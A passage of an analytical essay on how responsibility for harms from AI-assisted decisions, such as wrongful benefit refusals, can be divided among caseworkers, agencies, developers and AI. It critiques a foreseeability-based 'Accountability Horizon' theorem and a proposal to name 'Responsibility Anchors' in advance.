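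But a machine's prediction doesn't show that any person knew of the danger. A warning that nobody could reasonably have read in time shows that the system could have been better designed, but it shows little about anyone's state of mind. The argument is even weaker when Mukherjee and Chang extend it to "embedded knowledge" from training data. A large language model has absorbed text about almost every known danger, so its developer could be treated as having foreseen practically everything. They concede that courts would have to work out the limits. Inferring intent is similarly difficult, because a model can pick up tendencies that none of its developers wanted.

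Yao's method is better for disputes between a user and a developer over what the user authorised. Operational agency would help more when a developer or deployer cites the AI's independence to avoid responsibility. Both require opening the system and depend on records that the likely defendants hold. A court would still need ordinary evidence, such as targets and staff testimony, to determine the manager's part.

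### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that for some systems no method of tracing fault can succeed. Their theorem concerns shares of responsibility for a type of outcome, and it asks whether any division can satisfy four conditions, which they call axioms:

- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
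- Non-Vacuity: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where people and AI influence one another in a loop. The benefits office has no loop, because the model recommends, the caseworker decides, and her decision doesn't change what the model does. It would have one if she discussed each claim with a chatbot that adjusted its advice to her replies.

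The second ingredient is a measure of the AI's autonomy. Executive autonomy is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two, and $\hat\Lambda$ is the lowest product among the AI agents that belong to such loops. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its results with a probability above $1-\hat\Lambda$. If the smallest loop has $|C_{\min}|$ members, their shares $\rho_i$ can therefore add up to no more than

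$$\sum_{i}\rho_i\le |C_{\min}|\,(1-\hat\Lambda)$$

This total is below 1, so that Completeness fails, whenever

$$\hat\Lambda>1-\frac{1}{|C_{\min}|}$$

The right-hand side is the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, such as the caseworker and her chatbot. If the chatbot's executive autonomy is 0.7 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.8, then $\hat\Lambda$ is 0.56. Each of the two can then bear at most 44% of the responsibility, so 12% belongs to nobody.

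Tibebu and Shemtaga work through larger examples, for which they chose the autonomy values themselves:

| System | Smallest loop | $\hat\Lambda$ | Horizon | Most that the shares can add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decisions | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 |
| Financial trading | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 |
| The same trading system with more autonomy | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 |

They also generated 3,000 synthetic systems at random and found no exception to the rule. This is weak support, because they calculated the unassigned share from the same formula that gives the threshold. An exception would have meant a mistake in the program. They acknowledge that the experiments confirm only that the model is internally consistent.

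### How much the cap explains

The theorem depends mainly on combining a cap on every share with the requirement that the shares add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that the proof does not use Non-Vacuity. If the caps add up to less than 1, full allocation is impossible, whether or not the system contains a loop or an AI.

If a drunk driver has one chance in 1,000 of killing somebody on the way home, and she does kill somebody, the Foreseeability Bound limits her share of responsibility to 0.1%. Almost nobody would accept this. Foreseeability normally determines whether a person should have guarded against a risk, and if she should have, the low probability of harm doesn't reduce her responsibility when it happens.

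Office B has no loop but fails in the same way. Before anybody opens the slips, a given file has about a 5% chance of ending in a wrong decision. If the caseworker, manager, agency and provider could each foresee no more than that, their shares can't exceed 20% in total, which leaves 80% of the responsibility unassigned. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without loops are governable at any level of autonomy. Their proof that a satisfactory division exists below the threshold assumes that the caps add up to at least 100%, which is the point in question.

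The result also depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Hardly anyone could foresee that this claimant would be refused, but everyone at the agency could be nearly certain that it would wrongly refuse at least one claimant in a year. Under the broader description, the caps rise to almost 1 and the difficulty disappears. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that courts can assess foreseeability at this general level, but adds that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

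The derivation of the cap also has a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that people in the loop lack information about the AI's beliefs, and conclude that these people can't assign a high probability to the result. But someone without that information can still predict, with 99% confidence, an outcome that occurs in 99 cases out of 100.

The proof also assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome. This excludes the manager, the agency and the provider, unless one of them belongs to the loop. In a real office, the quota changes how the caseworker replies to the chatbot, and the provider designed how the chatbot responds to her. Some of the 12% that supposedly belongs to nobody may therefore belong to the people who set up the loop. Adding members to the smallest loop also makes full allocation easier, the reverse of the problem of many hands, because each new member brings another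 capped share.

The theorem is still useful as a warning against using one set of percentages for both compensation and blame. Compensation must be fully allocated so that the claimant gets all her money, but joint and several liability achieves this by dropping the cap. Blame does need something like a cap, since nobody should be condemned for what she couldn't have guarded against, but the shares don't have to add up to 1. Two burglars who plan a break-in together can each be fully to blame for it, and in an unlucky accident the total may be zero. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility may rest on the group, and they leave a method for dividing it among coalitions to later work.

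### Naming a risk-holder in advance

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that some arrangements cannot be made accountable however hard people try, but that changing the arrangement often helps. They compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only through an institution's rules. Similarly, an arrangement is unaccountable if nobody in it both holds the corresponding position and is fit to fill it.

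Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions that cause this on a scale. At one end are conditions that an organisation can fix with existing measures, such as allocating responsibility clearly among its teams. Most conditions lie in the middle and need new rules or different incentives, which the people who profit from the present ones may resist. At the far end are conditions that no rule can change, such as an AI's inability to experience punishment. Even there, they say, lawmakers can make a human liable regardless of fault or restrict the system's use. So the claim that accountability is impossible is strongest for the AI itself, and it doesn't rule out holding a person accountable for what the AI does.

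Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose choosing a "Responsibility Anchor" beforehand. This is a person, or an institutional role, with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after testing. An AI agent may carry out the work, but it can't be the anchor. The proposal is for companies whose AI agents can write and change software faster than anyone can decide whether the changes are acceptable.

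An organisation may have one anchor with the final word or several who must all consent. Wang and Liu's example is an online shop whose order system uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for those that close because payment took too long. Agents can quickly add a separate "expired" status throughout the software, but someone must still decide what happens when a payment arrives after the deadline. If orders and payments have separate anchors, the change stays pending until both accept it, even if every test has passed. If either area has no valid anchor, the change can't be accepted.

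To establish who has this authority, Wang and Liu would compare the formal rules, the technical permissions and what people do in practice, since a job title is not enough. If the rules name one official but another always overrides her, that conflict between rules and practice has to be resolved before anyone can validly accept the change. This guards against an organisation creating a "moral crumple zone" by appointing someone to take the blame without giving her the power to refuse.

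At Office B, the anchor could be the head of the benefits service but not the caseworker, who can't reject the model or lower the quota. Before the provider's update goes live, the head would have to see the model's error rate on the agency's own files and the 2% ceiling on the catch rate, then sign off on the update or refuse it. Signing would settle who has to appear before the tribunal or audit office and explain why the agency thought the risk acceptable. It wouldn't prove that the head was to blame for every later mistake, since the provider might have concealed a fault.

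Wang and Liu present the idea as a theory that still needs testing. Having several anchors could delay urgent repairs, and an official who signs fifty updates a week may come to approve them much as the caseworkers approve refusals. The word "accept" is also slightly misleading in a benefits office, because the claimants, whom nobody consulted, will lose money if the official is wrong. An official's signature should therefore commit the agency to compensating them, and it should lapse when the model, the quota or the law changes.
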